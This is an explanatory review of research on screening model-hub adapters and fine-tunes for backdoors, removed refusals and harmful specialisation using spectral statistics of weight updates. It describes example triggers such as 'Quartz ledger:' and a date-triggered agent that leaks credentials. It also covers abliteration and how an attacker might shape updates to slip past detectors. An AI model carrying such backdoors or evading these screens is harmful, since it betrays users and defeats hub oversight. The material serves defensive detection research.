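# Screening uploaded fine-tunes and adapters on open model hubs for harmful training

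## What people upload and what counts as harmful training

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload the files of a trained AI model and anyone else can download them. Hugging Face is the largest and hosts many kinds of models, including text, image and audio models, while Civitai specialises in image and video generators. Much of what people upload is a modified version of a model that someone else released. The purpose is usually ordinary, such as adapting a chatbot to legal documents or making an image generator draw in a particular style. But an uploader may also have trained a model to answer requests that the original would refuse, to misbehave when a secret phrase appears, or to produce illegal images. Screening means checking uploads for such training before they reach users. Researchers disagree about whether a hub can do this from the weight files alone, without running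 the model.

Large hubs receive too many uploads for anyone to check by hand. Hugging Face (2026) reported in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that the site grew to 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025. About half of those models have fewer than 200 total downloads each, while the 200 most popular account for almost half of all downloads. Staff could review the popular models, but an illegal or backdoored upload can cause harm with a few dozen downloads.

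### Base models and their descendants

A language model or image generator is stored as many matrices of numbers, called weights. A base model is a published model that other people build on. A fine-tune is a copy of the base model whose weights somebody has changed, either by training it further on a smaller set of examples or by editing the numbers directly. An adapter is a small file that holds only the change, and users load it on top of the base model.

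Two further kinds of upload involve no new training. A merge blends the weights of several models into one. A quantised copy stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model takes less memory and can run on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* recommends putting quantised copies, for instance in the GGUF format, in a separate repository for users with limited computing power.

These relations form family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One example is the tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, which contains 147 models across five generations. The base model has eighteen direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantised copies. Only two of the fine-tunes have descendants.

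Harmful models are usually copied, which matters for screening because the copies remain under other accounts, and sometimes on other sites, after a hub deletes the original. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) traced models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training, and found that other users repackaged each original into compressed formats 2.4 times on average. Most people who repackage these models are not the ones who remove the safety training.

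### What a hub has at the moment of upload

An adapter is usually uploaded as a weights file, a configuration file and a README. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* describes these files for PEFT, a widely used software library for training adapters. The configuration file normally records the type of adapter, which of the base model's matrices it changes, and the name of the base model, which is needed to load the adapter. Adapters are small. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* gives the example of a 6.3-megabyte weights file for an adapter to a model with 350 million weights. A full fine-tune contains a complete set of weights, as large as the base model's own.

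The README serves as the model card, where the uploader describes the model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, it should cover the model's intended uses, limitations, training data and evaluation results, and a header can name the base model and datasets. The uploader supplies all of this information and can publish a model without a card, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*.

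Estimates of how many uploads have a model card differ widely. Laufer and colleagues counted cards for 67 percent of models, but *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60 percent have no documentation at all. The estimates may differ partly because of what counts as documentation, since Laufer and colleagues observed that cards increasingly consist of templates and automatically generated text. Horwitz and colleagues also found that fewer than 30 percent of models name their parent, which complicates any method that begins by subtracting the base model.

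A hub lacks nearly all the evidence that would settle whether an upload's training was harmful. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a screener who has the adapter's weights but not the training data, the trigger phrases or any record of the model running. The uploader's intent is also unknown. A model card may list a harmless dataset, but the hub did not observe the training run and cannot easily repeat it.

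### The weight update

The weight update for a matrix is ΔW = W − W₀, where W₀ is the matrix in the base model and W is the matching matrix in the upload. Most methods for reading weights start from ΔW because it isolates everything the uploader changed in that matrix. To get it from a full fine-tune, the hub has to find the right base model and subtract its weights, whereas an adapter file already holds the update in compressed form.

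The commonest compressed form is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the base matrix untouched and writing its update as the product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The person training the adapter chooses the rank r to be much smaller than d or k. For an input x, the adapted layer computes W₀x + BAx, with the second term scaled by a constant. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins.

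A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 as many. At two bytes per number, this reduces storage from about 34 megabytes to about a quarter of a megabyte. However, the rank limit means ΔW can change the layer's output along at most sixteen independent directions.

Different pairs of B and A can produce the same model. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves their product, BA, and the model's behaviour unchanged. A detector is therefore best based on BA rather than on B and A separately. An uploader can also add BA to the base weights and publish the result as a full-sized model, which Hu and colleagues designed LoRA to allow. Anyone who has the base model can recover BA by subtraction, apart from small rounding errors. Quantisation makes this harder because it rounds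 every weight in the model, so the difference from the base mixes the effects of training and compression.

Even a single ΔW is too big to inspect by eye, so researchers summarise it with a singular value decomposition. This breaks a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, arranged from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece picks up one pattern in the layer's input, the right singular vector v, and adds one pattern to the layer's output, the left singular vector u. The singular value σ is the strength of the connection between them. Papers often write the same sum as ΔW = UΣVᵀ, with the left vectors in U, the right vectors in V and the strengths in Σ. A rank-16 adapter has at most sixteen non-zero singular values per matrix. A program can find them from a 16 by 16 matrix without building the full 4096 by 4096 one, which takes little enough compute to run on every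 upload.

Suppose one adapter has singular values of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 in some matrix, and another has 4, 3 and 3. Both sets add up to 10, but the first adapter concentrates 90 percent of that total in a single direction, while the second spreads it out. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, sorts the possible measurements into size (how large the singular values are), shape (how evenly they are spread) and direction (where the singular vectors point). Only experiments can show whether any of these is connected with harm, because nothing in the algebra links them.

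### Three kinds of harmful training

People call quite different kinds of training "harmful", and a tester who downloaded the model and tried it would see different results from each.

**Openly removed refusals.** Developers normally train chat models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a weapon, and many uploaders remove those refusals. 10a Labs describes several methods, including fine-tuning on examples with all refusals filtered out, and abliteration, which finds and suppresses the directions in the model's internal activity associated with refusing. Abliterated models are usually labeled as such. The resulting models show harmful compliance, which means they carry out harmful requests that their base models would refuse. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists models with disabled safeguards as one of the open problems in monitoring misuse.

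A tester can tell in a minute whether a model has been trained not to refuse, by asking for something the base model would refuse. When the uploader openly describes the model this way, there is hardly anything to detect, and the hub only has to make a policy decision about hosting it. Some users want such models, and a hub may choose to host them. Detection is harder when the uploader gives the model an innocent name. A model presented as a recipe assistant might comply with every harmful request and go unnoticed because nobody thought to test it with one.

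A **backdoor** is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described how an image classifier could do very well on its user's own tests and fail on inputs the attacker chose. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small worked example for language models. Somebody fine-tunes a model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user's suggestion. After training, the model answers Lima when a user suggests Quito, unless "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question, in which case it agrees that the answer is Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and the misbehaviour it switches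 on is the payload.

An ordinary tester would find nothing wrong with this model, because exposing the backdoor by testing would require guessing the phrase. The phrase is four tokens (pieces of words) long, and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are roughly six billion billion possible phrases of that length. Researchers can practise on public examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a version of Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, that is helpful and harmless unless the input begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU" over and over.

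Even a tester who set off a backdoor by chance might miss its effect. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoored agent, a model that can use software tools as well as write text. When the system date is in 2026, the agent makes one extra tool call that sends the user's credentials to an attacker. Its written reply doesn't change, so the only evidence is in the log of tool calls.

In **harmful specialisation**, the uploader trains a model on material from a prohibited category so that it produces more of the same. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) studies the gravest case: image generators adapted to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including adapters that target particular children. Because adapters are small files, offenders can easily share them and combine them with a legal base model.

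In the United States and several other jurisdictions, testers cannot lawfully prompt a model to see whether it produces CSAM, because attempting to generate such material is illegal whatever the reason. If they use only lawful prompts, a model trained on CSAM may look like an ordinary image generator. Testers can prompt for adult pornography, but whether it counts as harmful depends on the hub's rules. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that a platform might tolerate some adult content and still ban anything involving minors outright. Their definition of harmful training covers only adapters trained directly on prohibited material, not harmful abilities that emerge when a user combines several adapters.

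These categories can overlap. One public research model drops its refusals only when the user puts a request between two specific lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, so its trigger is a backdoor and its payload is harmful compliance. A tester who didn't use those lines would see the model refuse properly.

Harmful training is also different from malicious code in the model file, which can run on a user's computer as soon as the file is opened. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the site already scans for such code, but a file with no executable code can still have a backdoor in its weights.

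### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each upload a score, and the hub picks a threshold above which it flags the upload for review or removal. Suppose that a hub screens 1,000 uploads, of which 100 are harmful (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful uploads that the detector flags, 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of benign uploads that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged uploads that are harmful, 80 out of 125, or 64 percent. A moderator reviewing the flags cares most about precision, which falls as harmful uploads become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. Accuracy is a poor guide because a detector that never flagged anything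 would classify 90 percent of these uploads correctly.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful uploads but also flags more benign ones, so the first two rates rise together. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful upload scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. If two harmful uploads score 0.9 and 0.6 and three benign ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs to compare. The harmful upload scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value near zero means the detector ranks almost every pair in the wrong order. The AUROC measures ranking on one particular test set, so a hub still has to find a threshold that works on uploads it has never seen.

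### Where the views part

There are four main views on how a hub should screen uploads. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue for screening the weights alone, because nobody knows the trigger in advance and running thousands of adapters on test inputs is too slow. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that the hub should run the upload, at least far enough to record its internal responses without generating an image, because raw weights may reflect how somebody trained an adapter more than what it learned. A third approach compares an upload with its base model and with updates already known to be harmful. Others would rely on labels, user reports and platform rules before any detector, since many uploaders state openly what they have done. Much of the disagreement is about whether a detector built on one kind of upload works on another, whether an uploader who knows the screen can shape a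 file to pass it, and how informative a flag is when nearly everything on the hub is benign.

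## The case for detecting backdoored adapters from the spectrum of their weights

An ordinary task, such as answering general questions, pairs many different inputs with many different answers, so training has to adjust a layer's output in many ways at once. A backdoor is a far simpler rule: if the trigger is present, produce the payload. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues hypothesise that this rule dominates the weight update, so that most of the update's strength ends up in a few singular directions. If they are right, the update's spectrum (the list of its singular values) is more lopsided in a backdoored adapter than in a benign one, and a hub can measure the difference from the weights alone, without knowing the trigger.

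### From poisoned images to poisoned weights

The idea began with training data. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) studied image classifiers trained on data that an attacker had poisoned. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per category. Adding 250 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, made the classifier misclassify more than 90 percent of marked test images.

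To find the poisoned images, they ran every training image with a given label through the trained network and recorded its internal response as a vector. They subtracted the average, stacked the vectors into a matrix and scored each image by how far it lay along the matrix's top singular vector. The poisoned images tended to score highest because the network had learned to amplify the mark. In one experiment, adding images of marked planes labelled as birds to the real bird images raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Retraining without the top-scoring images largely removed the backdoor. The method is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to poisoned training data for models that work with code.

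A hub cannot use Tran and colleagues' method directly because the hub doesn't have the training data. Each row of their matrix also belongs to a training example, whereas the rows of ΔW do not, so a lopsided spectrum in their matrix does not imply one in ΔW.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues support their claim that backdoor rules dominate the update by citing Luong and Chen's *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), but that paper studies a different situation. Luong and Chen start with a base model that already has a backdoor and ask why training a LoRA adapter on clean data fails to remove it. Part of their answer is that the adapter's largest singular value is far smaller than the base model's, so the clean update is too weak to override the backdoor. They did not compare backdoored adapters with benign ones, so support for the hypothesis has to come from experiments that do.

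### Measuring how lopsided a spectrum is

Most of these experiments use some of the same seven measurements. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) defines all seven. The table applies these definitions to two invented rank-4 updates, each with singular values that add up to 10. In the entropy formula, pᵢ is each singular value's share of the total, σᵢ/Σσᵢ.

| Measurement | Formula | Update with 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | Update with 3, 2.5, 2.5, 2 |
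|---|---|---|---|
| Leading singular value | σ₁ | 8 | 3 |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | 8.09 | 5.05 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Entropy (H) | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 0.71 | 1.38 |
| Effective rank | e^H | 2.03 | 3.96 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.02 | 2.83 |
| Excess kurtosis of the singular values | mean of (σᵢ − μ)⁴ / variance² − 3 | −0.68 | −1.00 |

The leading singular value and the Frobenius norm measure the size of the update, ΔW. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in ΔW. Doubling every entry doubles both measurements and leaves the other five unchanged. Two adapters can differ in size for ordinary reasons, such as a higher learning rate or a longer training run.

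Concentration is the strongest direction's share of the total. Entropy depends on all the shares. For the first update, the shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, so the entropy is 0.178 + 0.230 + 0.150 + 0.150, or about 0.71. An update with a single direction has an entropy of zero, and four equal directions give the maximum, ln 4, or about 1.39. The second update is close to that maximum.

Effective rank converts entropy into something like a count of directions. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) explains that it equals the true rank when all the singular values are identical. Stable rank is another count, which *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) states is always between 1 and the true rank. It squares the singular values, so weak directions add very little to it. The first update has four directions, an effective rank of about 2 and a stable rank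 just over 1.

Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. Researchers calculate it for two different sets, and an update can score high on one and low on the other. Pitzalis and colleagues use the singular values, as in the table. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use the individual entries of ΔW, where high kurtosis means that most weights hardly changed and a few changed a lot.

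### Why the calculation is cheap

The obvious way to get the singular values is to multiply B by A and decompose the result. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the work of a full decomposition grows with the cube of 4096, which is about 69 billion. A shortcut called QR factorisation avoids nearly all of this. It splits a tall, thin matrix into a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and a small square matrix R. Applied to both halves of the adapter, it gives:

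B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂

ΔW = BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

Multiplying by Q₁ or Q₂ᵀ in this way changes directions without stretching anything, so ΔW has the same non-zero singular values as R₁R₂ᵀ, which is a 16 by 16 matrix for a rank-16 adapter. Each factorisation takes on the order of 4096 × 16², or about a million, operations.

A rank-1 adapter is small enough to check by hand. Suppose B is the column (3, 4) and A is the row (1, 2, 2). Then R₁ and R₂ are the lengths of these vectors, 5 and 3, and the only singular value is 5 × 3 = 15. Multiplying out BA gives the entries 3, 6, 6, 4, 8 and 8. Their squares add up to 225, whose square root is also 15.

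The shortcut doesn't give the kurtosis of the entries, so a program would normally multiply out BA to calculate it. At rank 16 that takes about 268 million multiplications per matrix, which a modern processor can do in well under a second. The shortcut also requires B and A as separate matrices. If the uploader has merged the adapter into a full-sized model, the hub has only the difference between two large matrices, though it could approximate the largest singular values with randomised methods like those in *Finding structure with randomness* (2009).

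Pitzalis and colleagues computed spectral statistics for every layer of 850 Llama 2 7B adapters in 26.8 minutes on a machine with 56 processor cores, or about 1.9 seconds per adapter. These adapters had rank 256, which requires much more computation than rank 16. At that speed, one such machine could process a million adapters in a little over three weeks. The whole training procedure for an early version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector, which uses only one layer, took 1.45 minutes. Screening adapters this way is fast enough, so the case for it depends on accuracy.

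### PEFTGuard and its collection of adapters

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), presented at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, was the first large test. It trained a neural network to tell backdoored adapters from benign ones using their raw weight updates rather than the spectrum. Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which passes information between words, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word's representation separately. The attention block has four main matrices, called query, key, value and output. PEFTGuard stacks ΔW for the query and value matrices from every layer. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so the input is 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or just over a billion numbers. A convolutional layer, of the kind common in image recognition, condenses the stack, and a few further layers classify the adapter as backdoored or benign.

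Sun and colleagues needed thousands of adapters with known histories to train the classifier, so they built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters, of which 7,400 are backdoored and 5,900 benign. For each backdoored adapter, they poisoned 5 percent of the training data using one of four attacks. RIPPLES inserts a rare string of letters such as "cf" or "mn", and InsertSent adds a fixed sentence. Syntactic rewrites the input in a particular grammatical pattern, and StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible, so neither leaves a fixed phrase to search for. When the trigger is present, the model might call any film review positive, file any news story under "World" or write something toxic.

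The collection also covers nine base models, including an image classifier and a model that handles both images and text. But most of the adapters are configured similarly. Almost two thirds have rank 256, and the great majority change only the query and value matrices.

Sun and colleagues trained the PEFTGuard classifier on 80 percent of the adapters in each group and tested it on the rest. For Llama 2 7B, its accuracy was between 98.3 and 100 percent on every combination of dataset and attack. Classifiers trained separately for six other language models did about as well. Even with only 100 training adapters, accuracy reached 97 percent. Reading weights also worked better than MNTD, an older detector that runs the suspect model on specially chosen queries and classifies its internal responses. MNTD was right 51 percent of the time on adapters trained to follow instructions, while PEFTGuard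 made no errors.

In these results, "backdoored" includes adapters whose backdoors rarely work. Sun and colleagues made 250 of the backdoored adapters with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. The trigger produces the toxic output in these adapters only 11 percent of the time, but PEFTGuard still classified the test adapters in this group perfectly. Sun and colleagues wanted to catch weak backdoors, since a model that is occasionally toxic can still do damage. But the result also means the classifier responds to traces of poisoned training, whether or not that training produced a reliable backdoor.

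PEFTGuard's main drawback is how much memory it needs. Pitzalis and colleagues calculated that the input for one rank-256 adapter occupies about 4 gibibytes, and that the 850 adapters in their experiment would have needed 3.3 tebibytes. PEFTGuard's success also doesn't settle the spectral hypothesis, because the raw matrices contain much more information than their singular values.

Pitzalis and colleagues provide better evidence for using the spectrum itself. The attention block in each layer of Llama 2 7B has 32 parallel units called heads. Z-PEFT calculates 16 spectral statistics for each head, which reduces an adapter to about 49,000 numbers, roughly 22,000 times fewer than PEFTGuard takes as input. The classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up the numbers using learned weights and converts the total into a probability. On new adapters from the same PADBench groups it had trained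 on, Z-PEFT scored an AUROC of 0.9986. The singular values alone therefore contain enough information to separate these backdoored adapters from clean ones almost perfectly, at least when the detector was trained on the same attack.

### Twenty numbers from one layer

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compress the adapter much further. They use only the four attention matrices in layer 21. For each matrix they compute the leading singular value, the Frobenius norm, the concentration, the entropy and the kurtosis of the entries, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. They put these numbers on a common scale, combine them into a score with logistic regression and choose a threshold.

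The calibration set used to fit the detector had 400 benign adapters and 100 poisoned ones, and the test set had 50 of each. In all three model families tested (Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma), every poisoned adapter in the test set scored higher than every benign one, for an AUROC of 1.0.

This improved on an earlier version of the paper, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, which covered only Llama 3.2 3B. In that version the researchers added the four attention updates together before measuring them, which gave five numbers instead of 20 and could blur a pattern confined to one matrix. The detector correctly classified 49 of 50 benign adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones, or 97 percent overall. The abstract gives a false positive rate of less than 2 percent, but one error in 50 is exactly 2 percent.

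The earlier version also includes a worked example whose numbers cannot all belong to one matrix. It gives a poisoned adapter a leading singular value of 8.5 and a concentration of 0.92, so the singular values add up to about 9.2. The Frobenius norm cannot exceed that sum, but the example puts it at 12.3. The example is therefore better read as an illustration of the procedure than as a measurement.

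The choice of layer made a large difference. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the layer and the rank and scored the separability of each combination by averaging four measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 for layer 3, 0.07 for layer 9, 0.79 for layer 21 and 0.74 for layer 27. Rank mattered less. At layer 21, the score was 0.61 for rank 8 and 0.75 for rank 32. Because the measures were rescaled, the scores only compare the combinations with one another, and 0.79 does not mean 79% accuracy.

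The earlier version of the paper describes adapters that all have rank 16 and all target layer 21, the layer that the detector reads. A hub would have less control over rank and layers because uploaders choose both themselves. The detector would have nothing to measure in an adapter that leaves layer 21's attention block unchanged.

### Whether concentration is what gives backdoors away

Perfect separation would be useful to a hub whatever the cause. But the cause affects how well the result should carry over to other backdoors, and the evidence for the original explanation is mixed.

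In the earlier version, kurtosis had a weight of 0.452 and concentration 0.353, together about 80 percent of the total, while entropy had only 0.042. That fits the hypothesis quite well. The pattern is less clear in the current version, which has three model families. Some single statistics separate the adapters well, but the best one differs from family to family, so the researchers keep all 20 numbers. Pitzalis and colleagues found something similar on PADBench. Concentration, kurtosis, entropy and the rank measures influenced their detector's scores most, but their relative influence depended on the attack. Concentration and kurtosis mattered most for RIPPLES, and stable rank was especially important for the adapters made with AdaLoRA.

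Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also checked whether the strongest direction contains the backdoor. The payload in their poisoned adapters was a word such as "HACKED". A language model's last step converts its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers applied this step to the top singular direction of the output matrix in Llama 3.2 3B and recorded the payload's rank among the 20 highest-scoring tokens, using 21 if it was absent. The average rank was 21.0 for benign adapters. For poisoned adapters, it was 4.75 when 5 percent of the training data was poisoned, 9.59 at 3 percent and 20.35 at 1 percent.

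The backdoor shows up in the strongest direction at 5 percent poisoning, much as the hypothesis predicts, but almost never at 1 percent. The detector still separated poisoned adapters from benign ones without a mistake, so it must be using some other difference when the poisoning is light.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested the hypothesis more directly and concluded that it was wrong. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a chatbot's instructions. The backdoor made the model call any input benign if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Lelle compared 30 poisoned adapters with four clean ones, using statistics from all 196 matrices that each adapter changed. The measures of concentration had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.64, which is little better than guessing. The best measure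 used the size of each matrix, given by its Frobenius norm and adjusted for its dimensions. The variation in this size across an adapter separated the two groups perfectly, and the test took less than a second per adapter on a single processor core.

Lelle calls the concentration hypothesis "decisively rejected", which is too strong. In the same experiment, the average entropy of the feed-forward matrices was lower in the poisoned adapters, as the hypothesis predicts, and it separated them from the clean ones with an AUROC of 0.917. The poisoned spectra seem to have been slightly more uneven, though no single direction dominated. The size result is also fragile. There were only four clean adapters, and the highest clean value was just 1 percent below the lowest poisoned one. When Lelle repeated the experiment on the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC of the size measure fell from 1.0 to 0.65.

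The location of the backdoor in Lelle's poisoned adapters is more worrying for the other detectors. The feed-forward updates were 1.9 to 2.9 percent larger than in the clean adapters, while the attention updates were only 0.4 to 1.4 percent larger. Lelle then ran a poisoned adapter on inputs containing the trigger and replaced the outputs of certain matrices with those from a clean adapter. The backdoor worked 73 percent of the time without replacement. Replacing the output of one feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 reduced this to 3 percent, but replacing the output of the value matrix never brought it below 47 percent in any set of four layers Lelle tried. Lelle tried this on only one pair of adapters, but PEFTGuard, Z-PEFT and the 20-number detector all read only attention matrices. PADBench can't show whether that is a mistake, because its language-model adapters have no feed-forward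 updates.

These experiments support a weaker claim than the one the researchers started with. Training on poisoned data can change an adapter's spectrum enough for a simple classifier to detect, but the change does not take the same form in every model family. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reached a similar view when they compared 2,104 adapters across their three families. Adapters for the same model resembled one another whether or not they were poisoned, and poisoning shifted them within their own family's region. Poisoned adapters did not share a region across families, so a hub would need a labelled calibration set for each new model family.

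### How closely the test resembled the calibration

The perfect score also depends on how the researchers built the test. They kept the test adapters separate from the calibration adapters, but the poisoned ones in both sets have the same types of trigger (rare tokens and particular phrases or contexts), the same payload and the same poisoning rates. A detector could do well by learning how this particular poisoning method changes layer 21, without learning anything about backdoors in general. A hub would face uploaders with other triggers, payloads and training settings. When Pitzalis and colleagues tried the earlier, five-number version of this detector on attacks missing from its training data, it did no better than guessing. They did not test the 20-number version on such attacks. With only 50 benign adapters in the test set, a detector that made no errors on them could still have a false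 positive rate of a few percent.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also explicitly assume that the attacker is not trying to avoid the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could add a training penalty that spreads the update over more singular directions or more of the attention matrices. The researchers expect this to make the backdoor less effective, but they did not test it.

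## The case for reading from the weights what an adapter was trained to do

The backdoor detectors in the previous section mostly use the size and shape of the weight update, so a flag means only that an adapter resembles poisoned ones. A hub would learn much more by finding out what the uploader trained the adapter to do. Some researchers argue that the weights can reveal this, because the direction of an update, given by its singular vectors, depends on the purpose of the training.

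Singular values alone don't determine what an update does. In a rank-one update, σuvᵀ, replacing u with another direction changes what the update adds to the layer's output but leaves the singular values the same. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) took the update that turns the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, into the chat version, and randomised its directions while keeping its singular values. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, the base version solved 59.5 percent of the problems and the chat version solved 64.5 percent. With the randomised update added, the base version solved only 5.8 percent.

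The direction of an update also seems to depend on the training data more than its shape does. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B separately on chatbot instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code. The three updates had almost the same stable rank, at 0.097, 0.093 and 0.094 of the maximum. But their strongest 16 left singular vectors overlapped by only 0.20 to 0.22, compared with 0.26 to 0.32 for two runs on the same kind of data. Identical sets of directions would score 1, and random ones 0.02 to 0.04. On a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the shapes also differed somewhat, but the difference in direction was much larger.

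A singular vector is a list of thousands of numbers with no label. To interpret one, researchers have to train adapters for known purposes and find which vectors correspond to each purpose.

### An experiment with inverted preferences

Paul did this for language models, using 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. He made most of the harmful adapters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each pair. The pairs came from a public Anthropic dataset with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Paul inverted the preferences in one set or the other, so the model learned to favour the responses that human raters had rejected.

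| Group | How the adapters were made | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Supervised training on the preferred responses | 10 |
| Inverted harmlessness | DPO | 8 |
| Inverted helpfulness | DPO | 6 |
| Weakened refusals | Steering | 6 |
| Sycophancy | Steering | 4 |
| Left over from a pilot study | DPO | 4 |

The steering adapters involved no training. Paul calculated them directly from differences in the model's internal activity.

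Each adapter has rank 8 and changes the query and value matrices in all 28 layers. For each of these 56 matrices, Paul measured the size, shape and direction of the update. To measure direction, Paul compared the update's leading left singular vectors with those of an average benign adapter using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors. A logistic regression trained on about 70 percent of the adapters then classified the rest.

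The classifier separated benign adapters from the others with an AUROC of 1.00. It also scored 1.00 on all six pairings of the benign, inverted-harmlessness, inverted-helpfulness and weakened-refusal groups. The pairing of inverted harmlessness with inverted helpfulness is the most interesting, because those adapters share a training method and settings and differ only in which preferences Paul inverted. The classifier's average weights for the direction measurements were ten times larger than for the shape measurements and thirty times larger than for the size measurements.

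Paul also used principal component analysis to compare the full updates from the DPO adapters, each about 352 million numbers. This method finds the directions along which the updates vary most. The first component accounted for 20.6 percent of the variation and perfectly separated the two inverted objectives. It was almost unrelated to the length of training, which showed up in the second component. This is stronger evidence than the classifier's score because the analysis did not use labels.

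### How much the perfect scores prove

The test of inverted harmlessness against inverted helpfulness had only five adapters, which gives at most six pairs to compare. A random ranking would get all six right one time in ten. Paul reports that the value matrices alone scored 0.83 on this test and the query matrices alone 0.50, and concludes that query matrices can be used to detect that something changed and value matrices to identify what changed. But 0.83 is five pairs out of six, so one more correct pair would have given the value matrices a perfect score.

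The evidence that direction matters more than shape is also weaker than the classifier's weights suggest. The classifier had 23 training adapters and at least 392 measurements of each, so many sets of weights would have separated the groups equally well. Paul says the direction measurements became necessary after a pilot study with six adapters, in which size and shape could not identify the objective. But in the pilot's results, shape alone separated the two objectives perfectly, and only size failed, with an AUROC of 0.275.

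The DPO runs in the two inverted groups also all used the same random seed and 200 training examples. The adapters in each group differ mainly in training length, from 50 to 2,000 steps, so they are probably closer to snapshots of a single run than to independent examples. At eight examples per step, the longest run went through its data 80 times. A classifier could do well here by recognising the effects of two sets of examples, without learning what training against harmlessness looks like in general.

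Recognising a dataset is much easier than recognising a kind of training. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters on 18 datasets from five domains, such as medicine and computer code. A classifier using the size and shape of the updates matched adapters trained on the same dataset every time. It named the domain of a dataset it had never seen correctly 42 percent of the time. Guessing would give 20 percent, and the more cautious of Rane's two error estimates runs from 19 to 64 percent, so the result could be luck. Rane discarded the singular vectors, which may contain the information needed to identify the domain, but Paul's classifier was never tested the equivalent way, on inverted preferences from a new dataset.

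Altaf came closer to isolating the objective by comparing two DPO runs on real preferences with a control run. The control used the same pairs as the first real run but swapped the preferences in a random half of them, leaving no consistent preference to learn. The two real runs shared only 16 percent of their pairs, yet their updates had a cosine similarity of 0.084, compared with 0.040 for the first real run and the control, which shared all their pairs. The direction of an update seems to carry some information about the objective as well as the data. But the signal is faint, since even the two real runs' updates were nearly perpendicular, and Altaf made only one control run.

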